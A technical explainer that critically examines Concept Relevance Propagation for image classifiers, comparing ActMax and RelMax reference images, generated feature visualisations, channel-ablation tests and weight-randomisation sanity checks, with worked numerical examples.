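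ActMax can only imitate this by sorting the images by label and then choosing the most activating ones in each class, which assumes that whatever activates a channel in a photograph is related to the photograph's label. In the small network with the classes "dog" and "lawn", the "grass" channel had a relevance of −1 for "dog" and 5 for "lawn". A photograph of a dog on a large lawn would activate "grass" strongly, so ActMax would show it as an example of how the channel supports "dog", even though the channel lowered the "dog" score. RelMax would place the photograph near the bottom of the list for "dog" and near the top for "lawn".

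#### Cropping and masking

To remove as much unrelated content as they can from each photograph, Achtibat and colleagues first find the neuron in the channel with the highest activation or relevance and crop the photograph to its receptive field, the part of the input that can affect that neuron. They compute this region with a backward pass from the neuron, using the flat rule in every layer. The flat rule ignores weights and activations, so every pixel connected to the neuron receives some relevance and all others receive none. Neurons near the edge of the image have smaller crops because part of their receptive field lies outside the picture.

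Cropping helps most in the early and middle layers. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, a receptive field is 196 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image, so the crop removes very little. The researchers therefore also compute a heatmap for the channel on the cropped image, smooth it, and black out every pixel where the heatmap is below 40% of its maximum.

The heatmap can start from the channel's own activations, to show what the channel responded to whatever the class, or from a class, to show where the channel contributed to that class. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the first kind with a channel whose reference images include a field of flowers. It isn't clear from the full photograph what it has in common with the other images. Cropping and masking leave some red and orange pots near the bottom left corner, and the other images also show red or orange things.

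The 40% threshold can hide most of the relevance in a heatmap. Suppose a heatmap has a bright patch of 10 pixels with a relevance of 10 each, and a faint area of 1,000 pixels with a relevance of 3 each. The threshold is 4, so the mask keeps only the bright patch. The picture shows 100 units of relevance out of 3,100, and a reader would name the channel after a detail that accounts for about 3% of its relevance. Masked pictures may therefore work less well for channels that respond to a faint texture all over the image than for those that respond to a small, striking object.

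### What RelMax changes in practice

The paper's clearest comparison of ActMax and RelMax uses channel 350, in the second-to-last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. Its ActMax reference images show cars in intense colours and vegetables with a coarse surface pattern. Of the ten ImageNet classes that activate it most on average, eight are vehicles, such as "ambulance", "minibus" and "fire truck", and the other two are "banana" and "artichoke". Under RelMax, the top three classes are "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", and the images are mostly grey. Achtibat and colleagues infer that strong colour matters less than ActMax suggests, and that the network uses the coarse pattern mainly to recognise reptiles. Bananas and artichokes have a similar structure to reptile scales, but their more saturated colours activate the channel more strongly without making it more useful to the network.

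To support this, the researchers compared the top image from each list. In the alligator photograph that RelMax ranked first, channel 350 was the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the ambulance photograph that ActMax ranked first, it was only the 27th, with 0.8%. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because RelMax chose the alligator for its high relevance. They do show that a channel can have little relevance, as CRP measures it, in the images that activate it most. Testing whether that measure is right would require switching the channel off and seeing which of the two predictions changes more.

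A simpler case comes from the first layer of the ResNet34 bird classifier, where a filter's weights show directly what it computes. Channels 38 and 55 both have large positive weights for green, and the ActMax images for both are green. But channel 38 also has strongly negative weights for red, while channel 55 has negative weights for blue. Yellow light is a mixture of red and green, so it suppresses channel 38 but activates channel 55 almost as strongly as pure green does. The RelMax images for channel 55 are yellow, and in a photograph of a bird with both colours, channel 55's relevance peaks on a yellow patch and channel 38's on a green one.

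Achtibat and colleagues describe yellow as the "true purpose" of channel 55. The weights don't quite establish that, since the channel responds to green at least as strongly, but they do suggest how the network could use it to detect yellow. If a later neuron subtracted channel 38 from channel 55, as in the earlier $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ example, the two would cancel on green feathers and leave a large value on yellow ones. ActMax would then show green feathers for channel 55, even though the later neuron outputs zero on them. In this case the ActMax images show what activates the channel most, while the RelMax images show where CRP assigns it the most relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both. In another channel, the ActMax images show thin white lines, such as whiskers and spiders' webs, and the RelMax images mostly show written characters.

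#### Sum or maximum

ActMax also depends more than RelMax on the choice between sum and maximum. The researchers collected four sets of images for channel 323 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, using the sum and the maximum with each criterion. Three have a maritime theme. The fourth, from ActMax with the maximum, mostly shows the legs of long-haired dogs. For channel 126, one layer lower, three sets show bow ties and neckties, and ActMax with the sum shows round shapes and the colour orange.

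Channel 323 seems to respond to the texture of water, which usually fills a large part of a photograph, so choosing its images by total activation works well, but choosing them by the single highest activation doesn't. Channel 126 seems to respond to something small that rarely appears more than once, so the opposite holds. Other researchers had observed that the sum finds better images for simple, low-level patterns and the maximum for more complex ones, and they proposed a mixture that adds up the highest activation in each small area of the channel. But a layer's depth doesn't determine whether the sum or the maximum works better, since these two channels are only one layer apart and need different methods. Choosing a method requires knowing how large a channel's concept is, which is part of what the images are supposed to show.

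With RelMax, both variants agreed in both cases. Their agreement with one of the ActMax sets is better evidence than their agreement with each other, because activation doesn't depend on propagation rules. Achtibat and colleagues also measured how many images the sum and maximum sets shared across the convolutional layers of VGG-16, using the top 8 and the top 32 images for each channel. The RelMax sets generally overlapped more than the ActMax sets. In the early layers the overlap was small for both, which the researchers attributed to the number of candidates. A simple feature such as a red stripe appears in so many photographs that two lists of examples may have none in common. When the researchers compared ActMax with RelMax, using the sum for both, the sets shared less than 30% of their images.

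Stability doesn't make the images correct, since a criterion that always chose the same misleading photographs would be perfectly stable. Part of RelMax's stability may come from its tendency to select photographs with high logits, which raise both the sum and the maximum and so push the same photographs to the top of both lists. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to measure which method explains a concept better, since the images are meant to convey a meaning to a person.

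### Making images instead of finding them

ActMax and RelMax select images from a dataset, so they cannot separate two features that always occur together in it. Feature visualisation can instead create an image for a channel. The simplest method, gradient ascent, starts with random pixels. It computes how a slight change to each pixel would affect the channel's activation, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation. It repeats these two steps until the activation is high.

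Without further constraints the result usually looks like noise. A network can respond very strongly to fine, high-frequency patterns that mean nothing to people and don't occur in photographs. Most methods therefore maximise the activation minus a penalty:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \; L(x) - \lambda \, \mathcal{R}(x)$$

Here $L(x)$ is the activation or another quantity to maximise, $\mathcal{R}(x)$ measures how unnatural the image looks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A common penalty sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, and another approach blurs the image after every step. Both remove real edges as well as noise, so they can hide a feature that the channel detects. Another common remedy shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random during optimisation, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain.

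These remedies work on older networks such as VGG-16 but often fail on larger, more recent ones, according to Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They generated images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer, a classifier that uses attention layers instead of convolutions. These images had far more of their energy in high frequencies than real photographs did, a difference the researchers didn't see with VGG.

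Their own method, MACO, builds on the fact that any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark stripes fall. People recognise objects mainly by the phases. MACO therefore sets the magnitudes to their average over a collection of natural images, such as ImageNet, and never changes them. It optimises only the phases:

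$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ L\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big]$$

In this formula, $r$ contains the fixed magnitudes and $\varphi$ the phases, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns them back into an image, and $\tau$ is a random crop with some added noise. The fixed magnitudes prevent the optimisation from filling the image with high-frequency noise, so MACO doesn't need a penalty term. MACO also averages the gradients from all the steps into a map of which parts of the image mattered, and makes the other parts transparent. This is roughly what CRP's mask does for a photograph.

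Fel and colleagues used MACO to make images for classes and for individual channels inside a vision transformer. A CRP explanation would need images that represent hidden channels well, but their numerical comparison with older methods doesn't test this because its scores apply only to class images. MACO's fixed magnitudes could also prevent it from making the best image for some channels. For example, a channel that detects fine, regular stripes would respond best to an image with most of its energy in a few high frequencies, which MACO can't produce.

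#### Borrowing a generative model

Searching only among the images that a generative model can produce gives much more realistic pictures. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) does this with Stable Diffusion, a model that creates images from text. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a numerical encoding of the text, until an image remains. DiG-IN adds no randomness after the start, so the same noise and encodings always produce the same image. It can then calculate how a small change in the noise or the encodings would alter a neuron's activation in the classifier being explained. It adjusts them repeatedly, with a separate encoding for each noise-removal step, until the generated image activates the neuron as much or as little as possible.

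The user doesn't have to describe what the neuron detects, which they couldn't do if that is what they want to find out. The method also works on any image classifier without retraining the diffusion model.

Augustin and colleagues generated images that maximise and minimise the activation of a ResNet50 neuron that earlier work had labelled as a spurious feature for "fiddler crab", meaning that it detects something other than the crab. They found that the neuron is associated with sand. This is harder to conclude from real photographs, because fiddler crabs live on shores and many photographs of them show both the crab and the sand. With a generated pair, one can look for what changes as the activation rises and falls.

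Fel and colleagues object to all methods that use a generative model to make the images, because one can't tell which parts of a picture come from the network being explained and which from the generative model. They also exclude these methods from their benchmark, because a learned model of natural images will score well on realism by construction. A diffusion model that has learned what beaches look like may add waves and shells to a picture of sand whether or not the neuron responds to them. If the neuron responds to something the diffusion model can't generate, the picture won't show it.

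Augustin and colleagues address part of this problem by checking their findings on real photographs. They generated images on which two classifiers disagreed as much as possible, one trained on ImageNet and the other based on CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with the text of the class names. The generated images suggested that CLIP labels plain waffles as "waffle iron" and stone bridges as "steel arch bridge". They then searched LAION-5B, a very large collection of web images, for real photographs of waffles and arch bridges, and CLIP made the same mistakes. One could test a hidden channel the same way, by generating an image, guessing the feature from it, and measuring the channel's activation on real photographs with and without that feature.

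For hidden units, both MACO and DiG-IN maximise activation, so they are forms of ActMax and share its weakness. Gradient ascent on the first channel of the $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ unit would make $x_1$ as large as possible regardless of $x_2$. The result could be a clear image of something that never activates the unit.

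## Does removing the channels that CRP ranks highest change the prediction?

One way to check how much a channel contributed is ablation, which means switching the channel off and running the network again. If the "dots" channels supplied more of the Northern Flicker score than "red spot" did, the score should fall further without "dots" than without "red spot". If the five channels in the explanation account for the prediction, the network should do badly with those five switched off and fairly well with most of the others switched off. Ablations need no human judgement, as Jacovi and Goldberg require of faithfulness tests.

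In the small network from earlier, "dog" had a score of 5, to which "fur" contributed 4, "eye" 2 and "grass" −1. If we remove the channels from most to least relevant, the score goes from 5 to 1, then to −1 and finally to 0. If we start with the least relevant, it goes from 5 to 6, then to 4 and finally to 0. If a ranking is good, the score falls earlier when we remove the most relevant channels first than when we remove them last.

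### Filter flipping in a VGG-16

Achtibat and colleagues call this procedure filter flipping and ran it on a VGG-16 with 250 randomly drawn ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they ranked the channels of one layer by relevance, set the top channel to zero everywhere in the image, and recorded the network's confidence in the class. They then removed the next channel as well, and so on down the ranking. They also ran the procedure from the bottom of the ranking up. They used only predictions with a probability above 50%, so the results don't cover uncertain cases, where people may most want an explanation.

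In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels, the averages were as follows.

| Share | Channels that hold this share of the positive relevance | Channels whose removal cuts confidence by this share |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 58 | 14 |
| 90% | 74 | 16 |
| 95% | 100 | 20 |

About 300 channels played no part in a typical prediction. When the researchers removed the least relevant channels first, the model's confidence fell below 15% of its original value only when about four channels were left, and below 5% when two were left.

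Achtibat and colleagues conclude that one can understand a prediction, or at least get a good overview of it, from a small fraction of the channels. That requires the top channels to be sufficient for the prediction as well as necessary, and removing them tests only whether they are necessary. If a network recognised a safe only when twenty channels were all active, removing any one of them would ruin the prediction, but studying that one channel would explain little. Removing the least relevant channels first is a better test of sufficiency, because it leaves only the top channels in place. The result is encouraging, but the counts Achtibat and colleagues give are for the point where confidence had almost gone, so they don't show how many channels the network needs to keep, say, 90% of it. The test also starts by removing channels that counted against the class, as with "grass" above, and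 this usually raises confidence.

Removing 14 channels cuts confidence by 85%, but it takes 58 channels to account for 85% of the relevance. This may be partly because of how networks turn logits into probabilities. The paper mentions both logits and confidence, and doesn't state outright which of them the curves show. Suppose they show probabilities, and the predicted class has a logit of 10 while its only serious rival has 5. The predicted class then has a probability of 99.3%. If we remove channels that supplied 70% of its logit and the rival's logit stays the same, its logit drops to 3 and its probability to 12%. Confidence falls by 88%, although the removed channels supplied only 70% of the logit. The 14-channel figure is therefore not a better answer than 58 to how many channels a prediction depends on.

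The researchers also tested a middle layer and the first layer, for which they don't give exact counts. Removing a few top channels still caused large drops in confidence, but confidence fell more slowly than in the last convolutional layer. It also began to fall earlier when they removed the least relevant channels first. The ranking therefore separates channels that matter from channels that don't less sharply in these layers. The researchers suggest this is because simple features such as edges serve many classes and can partly replace one another.

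#### Layers that the signal can bypass

In a ResNet34, shortcut connections carry the input of a group of layers around the group and add it to the group's output, so information can reach the prediction without passing through every layer. Achtibat and colleagues compared a layer that held about 52% of the total relevance on average with one that held about 0.6%. Switching off channels in the first layer strongly affected the prediction. When they switched off every channel in the second, the network still kept more than 80% of its confidence on average. CRP's relevances therefore indicated well which layer mattered.

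The layer with 52% of the relevance is at the same place in the network as the layer containing the five channels in the flicker explanation. If relevance was split similarly in the bird classifier, nearly half of the flicker score bypassed that layer, so even all of its channels together could not account for the whole prediction.

#### Groups and single channels

These results are good evidence that CRP puts influential channels near the top of its ranking, at least in the VGG-16's last convolutional layer. They are weaker evidence about any one channel, because the score after removing several channels doesn't depend on the order in which they were removed. If a ranking wrongly put "eye" above "fur", the dog score would go from 5 to 3 to −1 instead of from 5 to 1 to −1. Similarly, shuffling the top 14 channels in the VGG-16 wouldn't change its confidence after all 14 are removed.

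The curves also don't show whether a channel with 6% of the relevance matters twice as much as one with 3%. Testing that would require removing a few channels at a time and comparing the fall in the score with the sum of their relevances. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) mention such tests for parts of the input in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, but Achtibat and colleagues report none for channels. Filter flipping also doesn't use the reference images, so it can't show whether the channels are named correctly.

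### Would a simpler ranking do as well?

Removing channels in any order will eventually ruin a prediction, so a falling curve shows little about CRP's ranking unless it is compared with curves for other rankings. Achtibat and colleagues don't report results for channels ranked by activation, by gradient times activation or at random.

Removing features in random order can also change a prediction considerably. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tested a model that predicts patients' mortality, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a list of features of which only a few are active at once. Removing the 26 highest-ranked features changed the predicted probability by 0.170, while removing 26 in random order changed it by 0.099. Without the random control, the ranking would have been credited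 with the whole change, though more than half of it would have happened anyway.

Random removal does little in some other networks. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranked the channels of an image classifier by how strongly each one's reconstruction of a photograph concentrated on a cat's tail. With 70% of the channels removed, the class probability was 0.61 when the highest-ranked went first, 0.83 when the order was random, and 0.88 when the lowest-ranked went first. The VGG-16 probably behaves more like this network, because random removal would mostly remove its roughly 300 idle channels. This is a guess, and it depends on CRP being right that those channels are idle.

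Rankings by activation or gradient are stronger alternatives to relevance, since they take little compute and need no special propagation rules. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), from the group that introduced CRP, compared all three in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, which adapts CRP to networks that outline or locate objects in images. The researchers set channels to zero in order of rank in about 20 layers of each of four networks, using 100 random predictions per network. The scores in the table reflect how far and how quickly the output fell. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

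| Ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z-plus rule | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Highest activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Mean activation | 2.91 | 2.11 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

The gamma rule lies between the plain rule and z-plus. It gives positive contributions some extra weight but keeps the negative ones. With the usual setting of 0.25, it would divide the dog score into 3.85 for "fur", 1.92 for "eye" and −0.77 for "grass".

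All four relevance and gradient rankings beat both activation rankings on every network. This is the best evidence so far that relevance is better than activation at identifying the channels a network uses. The evidence for CRP's usual choice of LRP rules is weaker. The z-plus rule, which CRP applies to most convolutions, did worst of the three LRP rules on three of the four networks, and the gradient alone beat it on UNet and DeepLabV3+. The epsilon rule did best on both YOLO networks. With a small constant, it is practically the same as gradient times activation in a ReLU network.

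Dreyer and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, starting with every channel in the layer at zero and restoring the most relevant ones first. The results were mostly similar, but on YOLOv6 mean activation scored 1.35, better than the gradient's 1.19 and almost as good as the epsilon rule's 1.37.

They explain that the gradient measures how sensitive the network is to small changes, so removing the channels ranked highest by gradient or epsilon often causes the steepest initial falls in the prediction, while gamma and z-plus rankings often do better once many channels are gone. They favour the gamma rule as a compromise, because gradient and epsilon scores vary more between images of the same class, which makes explanations harder to read. That is a reasonable preference for readability, but it doesn't make the gamma or z-plus scores more faithful.

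The comparison may also overstate CRP's advantage over ranking channels by activation for ordinary image classifiers. Pictures in these datasets often contain several objects. When a picture shows a horse and its rider, channels for both are active, but only some of them matter for detecting the horse. Most ImageNet photographs have one main subject, so the most active channels are more likely to be relevant to its class.

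Dreyer and colleagues also found that, under z-plus, it took between 22% and 53% of a layer's channels to reach 80% of its total relevance, depending on the network. In the VGG-16's last convolutional layer, 11% of the channels held 85% of the positive relevance. The two counts aren't fully comparable, but they suggest that an explanation with five channels leaves out even more of the relevance in Dreyer and colleagues' networks than in the VGG-16.

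A ranking has an advantage if the method that produced it resembles the test. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared two ways of ranking concepts in a ResNet50, using half a million images in total. TCAV measures whether a class score rises when activations move in a concept's direction. The other method uses Sobol indices, which are calculated by varying the strength of all the concepts and working out how much of the change in the output each one accounts for. The Sobol ranking did better both when the researchers removed concepts and when they added them, which isn't surprising because the method, like the test, changes concepts and observes the output. LRP doesn't have this advantage, so its good scores compared with ranking by activation are somewhat more impressive.

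The result also depends on which output one records. In the small network, "grass" mattered mostly through its effect on the rival class "lawn", and filter flipping would miss this effect if it recorded only the output for "dog". *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) therefore scores a ranking by how much removing the ranking's top concepts changes the margin between two classes, compared with a random ranking or a general ranking for the class. Its tests cover 202 pairs of classes and remove two concepts each time.

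### When two channels cover for each other

Ablation can also miss a channel that matters. Suppose that a network computes

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

from two channels, $a$ and $b$, which are both 1. The sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and $y$ is 1. If we remove $a$, the sum is 0 and $y$ is still 1. The same happens if we remove only $b$. If we remove both, the sum is 1 and $y$ falls to 0. The network effectively checks whether at least one of the channels is active.

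The plain rule gives both channels a relevance of 0, because a ReLU that outputs 0 receives no relevance to pass down. All of the relevance goes to the constant 1 at the front of the formula. The z-plus rule doesn't change this, because the ReLU still has no relevance to pass on. CRP and single-channel removal agree here, but both are misleading, because the output depends entirely on $a$ and $b$.

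Filter flipping can catch this error, but only when it removes the least relevant channels first. Suppose a third channel, $c$, is also 1 and adds directly to the output, so that the total is 2 and $c$ has a relevance of 1. Removing $a$ first changes nothing, but then removing $b$ halves the output, even though neither channel had any relevance. If many such pairs had supported predictions in the VGG-16's last convolutional layer, confidence would have fallen early in this order, but it didn't. The earlier fall in the lower layers could come partly from redundant channels, which would fit Achtibat and colleagues' suggestion that simple features can replace one another.

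Shapley values handle the example better. They average the effect of adding a channel over all combinations of the other channels, so $a$ and $b$ would each get half of $y$. But the number of combinations doubles with every channel, so a layer with 512 channels has far too many to try. Estimating the values from a sample, as Blücher and colleagues did for image regions, still takes many runs of the network, whereas LRP needs one backward pass.

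Another option is to build a network whose concept contributions add up exactly to the score. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) did this in *FaCT*, using a sparse autoencoder and a type of layer called B-cos. They report that these contributions do better than existing approximate measures of a concept's importance. But even when contributions add up to the score, a concept's contribution may differ from the effect of removing it. A B-cos unit multiplies its weighted sum by a number that measures how well the input's direction matches that of the weights. For example, if a unit has two inputs of 1 and two weights of 0.71, the match is 1, so the output is 1.41 and each input contributes 0.71. Removing one input reduces both the sum and the match to 0.71, so the output falls by 0.91 to 0.50, a larger drop than the input's contribution.

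### What to put in a channel's place

Setting a channel to zero doesn't always simulate the absence of its concept. After a ReLU, zero is a common value, and it usually means that the channel found nothing. But a photograph might never produce zeros in twenty related channels at once, in which case the later layers receive a combination they never saw in training. Some channels are also never close to zero. Suppose that a channel $c$ lies between 4 and 6 in every photograph and the score is

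$$10 - \text{ReLU}(5 - c)$$

In a photograph with $c = 5$, the score is 10. Setting $c$ to zero lowers the score to 5, although this channel could not lower it below 9 in any real photograph.

One remedy is to replace the channel's activation with its average over a dataset, which would be about 5 here and leave the score at 10. Another is to copy the activation from a different photograph, which gives a score between 9 and 10. But these replacements measure something different from zeroing. If a channel adds 4 to the score in every photograph, replacing its activation with the average has no effect, while zeroing it lowers the score by 4. The plain LRP rule measures contributions relative to a reference point close to zero, so zeroing is the fairer test of its scores. Replacement is better for finding what distinguishes this image from others.

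Achtibat and colleagues used replacement on a skin-lesion classifier. In photographs containing a band-aid, they replaced the activations at its position with averages from a picture of plain skin. This is a more natural change than zeroing, but they replaced every channel at that position, so they tested the band-aid as a whole and not the channels CRP had singled out.

#### Evidence from removing pixels

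Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly for pixels. Pixel flipping, the original form of the test, removes the most relevant pixels first and tracks the model's output. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that the output falls both because information is lost and because an image with isolated blank pixels is strange, and it includes a random-noise case to show the effect. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled in the removed pixels from their surroundings to avoid visible artefacts. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, produced by far the fastest initial fall, but the fall then stalled. The paper connects this with adversarial examples, small changes that mislead a network, and reports that LRP didn't run into them. A steep initial fall therefore doesn't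 always mean a better ranking, and this may also apply to the gradient rankings of channels that Dreyer and colleagues tested.

Blücher and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They divided 100 ImageNet images into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 patches and replaced patches in five ways, including with the dataset's average colour, patches from random training images, and content generated by a diffusion model. With two versions of a ResNet50, this gave 40 set-ups, each of which they used to rank the same explanation methods, among them LRP and a random baseline. Removing the most relevant patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23, so someone who wanted a particular method to win could choose a suitable set-up. Rong, Leemann and colleagues, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, had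 also noted that different ways of perturbing pixels produce conflicting rankings.

Natural-looking replacements weren't always better. Patches from other training images made the networks' confidence fall steeply, because they contradicted the rest of the picture. Copying activations from another photograph into a hidden layer could cause the same problem. A replacement that looks unnatural to people can be harmless. One of the ResNet50s, trained with more elaborate image distortions, confidently recognised the right class even when large parts of the image were plain colour, but the other did not.

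Blücher and colleagues solved this by subtracting the curve for removing the most relevant patches first from the curve for removing the least relevant first. Much of the damage from the replacement itself affects both curves, so it largely cancels out. The 40 set-ups then produced only 7 different rankings, which disagreed only about neighbouring methods low on the list. LRP scored 0.35, the best of the methods that assign relevance to single pixels, and Shapley values scored up to 0.47. One of the three researchers works in the Fraunhofer group that developed CRP, but the result is at least consistent across many set-ups. It supports LRP's heatmaps, but not its ranking of hidden channels. Achtibat and colleagues ran filter flipping in both directions, so one could calculate the same difference for channels, but the only replacement they used was zero.

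#### Retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining a network after removing features, so that its training data has the same gaps as its test data. This takes a lot of compute, and it tests a different network from the one that made the prediction. In the example with $a$ and $b$, a network retrained without $a$ could learn to rely on $b$. If its accuracy didn't change, we would learn that $a$ was not needed for the task, but not whether the original network used it. Training a network once on images with parts missing takes less compute, and later removals then resemble its training data. But this works only for networks trained that way, and most existing networks weren't.

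### Removing the concept from the picture

Instead of changing activations, one can remove an object or part from the image itself, so that the network still processes a picture that makes sense. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of artificial birds for this purpose. Because the images are synthetic, researchers can leave out a single body part and compare the network's output with and without it to check whether an explanation gave that part the right importance. The results are limited to networks trained on artificial birds, and a method that explains them well may do less well on photographs.

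*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) removed concepts from real photographs of a class. It measured how much the class probability fell and how much the concept's importance fell according to Visual-TCAV, a different explanation method from CRP. Across all the concepts and classifiers, the rank correlation between the two falls was 0.656. Larger falls in importance tended to go with larger falls in probability, but there were many exceptions.

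*ConEx* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which a segmentation model outlines the concepts in 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. It then masks or reveals these regions in order of importance and tracks the network's output. But masking again produces unnatural images, and Blücher and colleagues point out that a mask that follows an object's outline can still show what the object is.

Changing the image would test claims about CRP's explanations that filter flipping can't test. Someone could paint over the red stripe on the Northern Flicker's head and measure the class score and channel 10's activation and relevance. If all three fell, that would support the name "red spot" and the claim that the channel contributed through the head. If the score fell but the channel's activation and relevance stayed the same, the network would be using the stripe through some other channel. Painting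 over the stripe changes many channels at once, though, so the fall in the score wouldn't show how much channel 10 had contributed. Measuring that would still require switching off the channel itself.

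## Do the scores depend on the trained network, or mostly on the image?

A randomisation test replaces some of a network's learned weights with random numbers and recomputes the explanation for the same image. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on the learned values of those weights. Ablation tests instead keep the weights and remove something that passes through them.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* because good-looking heatmaps can mislead. An edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture, uses no neural network, yet its output looks much like the heatmaps of some explanation methods. If a network correctly classified a photo as a bird, the edge detector's output would even seem to explain the prediction, because the marked outlines would be on the bird.

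### Randomising the weights from the top

Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights layer by layer, starting with the last layer, which produces the logits, until no learned weights were left. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original. In another version they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, although these networks could only guess the labels of new images. If an explanation looks the same for such a network as for a properly trained one, it reveals nothing about how the trained network connects images with labels.

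Heatmaps of the plain gradient changed with the weights. So did those of Grad-CAM, which combines the maps of the last convolutional layer according to their gradients. Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way down, hardly changed at all. (Other researchers later found a bug in the code that kept these heatmaps identical in the early layers, but their own tests confirmed that the method is insensitive to the later ones.)

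After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, gradient times input still showed the outline of the bird, but the signs of its scores were scrambled. Whether the method passes therefore depends on how one compares heatmaps. If the scores (3, 3, −1) become (−3, 3, 1), the two heatmaps are identical when one ignores signs, although two of the three pixels have changed sign. The same applies to LRP's plain rule, which equals gradient times input in ReLU networks.

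### How z-plus loses the class

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) extended the test to methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules, including most versions of LRP. Its main argument is about the z-plus rule, which CRP uses for most convolutions.

For a given image, a layer's part in the backward pass is a matrix. Each column lists the shares of one upper neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. Under z-plus, no share is negative and each column adds up to 1. Suppose that the upper neurons are "dog" and "cat", and that "dog" gives 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, while "cat" gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If two more layers happen to divide relevance in the same way, the complete pass is

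$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}^3 = \begin{pmatrix}0.583 & 0.556\\ 0.417 & 0.444\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is the heatmap for "dog" and the second is for "cat". Their corresponding entries differ by 0.3 after one layer and 0.027 after three, and would differ by about 0.000006 after ten.

This happens because each layer takes averages. After two layers, the relevance from "dog" is an average of the second layer's columns weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, and the relevance from "cat" is an average of the same columns weighted by 0.4 and 0.6. These two averages are closer together than the columns themselves, and the next layer averages again. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long enough product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix whose columns are all multiples of a single column (a rank-1 matrix). From then on, the class and the layers near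 the output can change only the overall scale of the heatmap's values, and rescaling the heatmap for display removes that difference.

The total relevance was 1 for both classes throughout, so conservation does not prevent this loss. Negative shares can prevent it. Under the plain rule, one neuron's shares might be 3 and −2, and another's −1 and 2. Each pair still adds up to 1, but the layer no longer averages the relevance it receives. If it received (0.7, 0.3) for "dog" and (0.4, 0.6) for "cat", it would turn them into (1.8, −0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), and the difference between the classes would grow from 0.3 to 1.2. But a few negative shares may not be enough. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of matrices and found that they still converged if the negative entries had a small enough weight.

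The theorem excludes matrices in which two columns have no overlap. This matters in convolutional networks because filters at distant positions share no inputs, so their columns can't mix until a pass has gone through enough layers. The convergence therefore starts locally. At each position, the pass loses the information about which upper channel the relevance came from, but it still keeps the left side of the image separate from the right.

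#### What the experiments found

Sixt and colleagues tested a VGG-16, a ResNet50 and a six-layer network for small pictures, using 200 images. They first compared the heatmap for the correct class with one for a random class, without changing the network. They measured the structural similarity of the heatmaps with SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures. Methods that converge, including z-plus, scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, z-plus heatmaps of a VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. Randomising the weights from the top down divided the methods into the same two groups.

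To see where the information disappears, they started the backward pass from two different random sets of relevance values and compared the results at each layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. All methods reached at least 0.99 except LRP's plain rule and DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference input. For z-plus, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. A version of LRP that gives negative contributions some weight also converged. One that gives them much more weight converged less strongly on the VGG-16, but its heatmaps were noisy.

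These results are for z-plus in every layer, whereas CRP usually uses the epsilon rule at the top, which keeps signs. Sixt and colleagues tested a similar mixture, with the plain rule at the top and z-plus below. On the VGG-16, the heatmaps changed when they randomised the weights, but mostly in the brightness of whole areas, while the pattern within each area stayed much the same. On the ResNet50, the mixture didn't solve the problem. A ResNet50 has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional maps are just 7 by 7 positions, so a few convolutions can mix relevance from the whole image.

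#### The right object for the wrong answer

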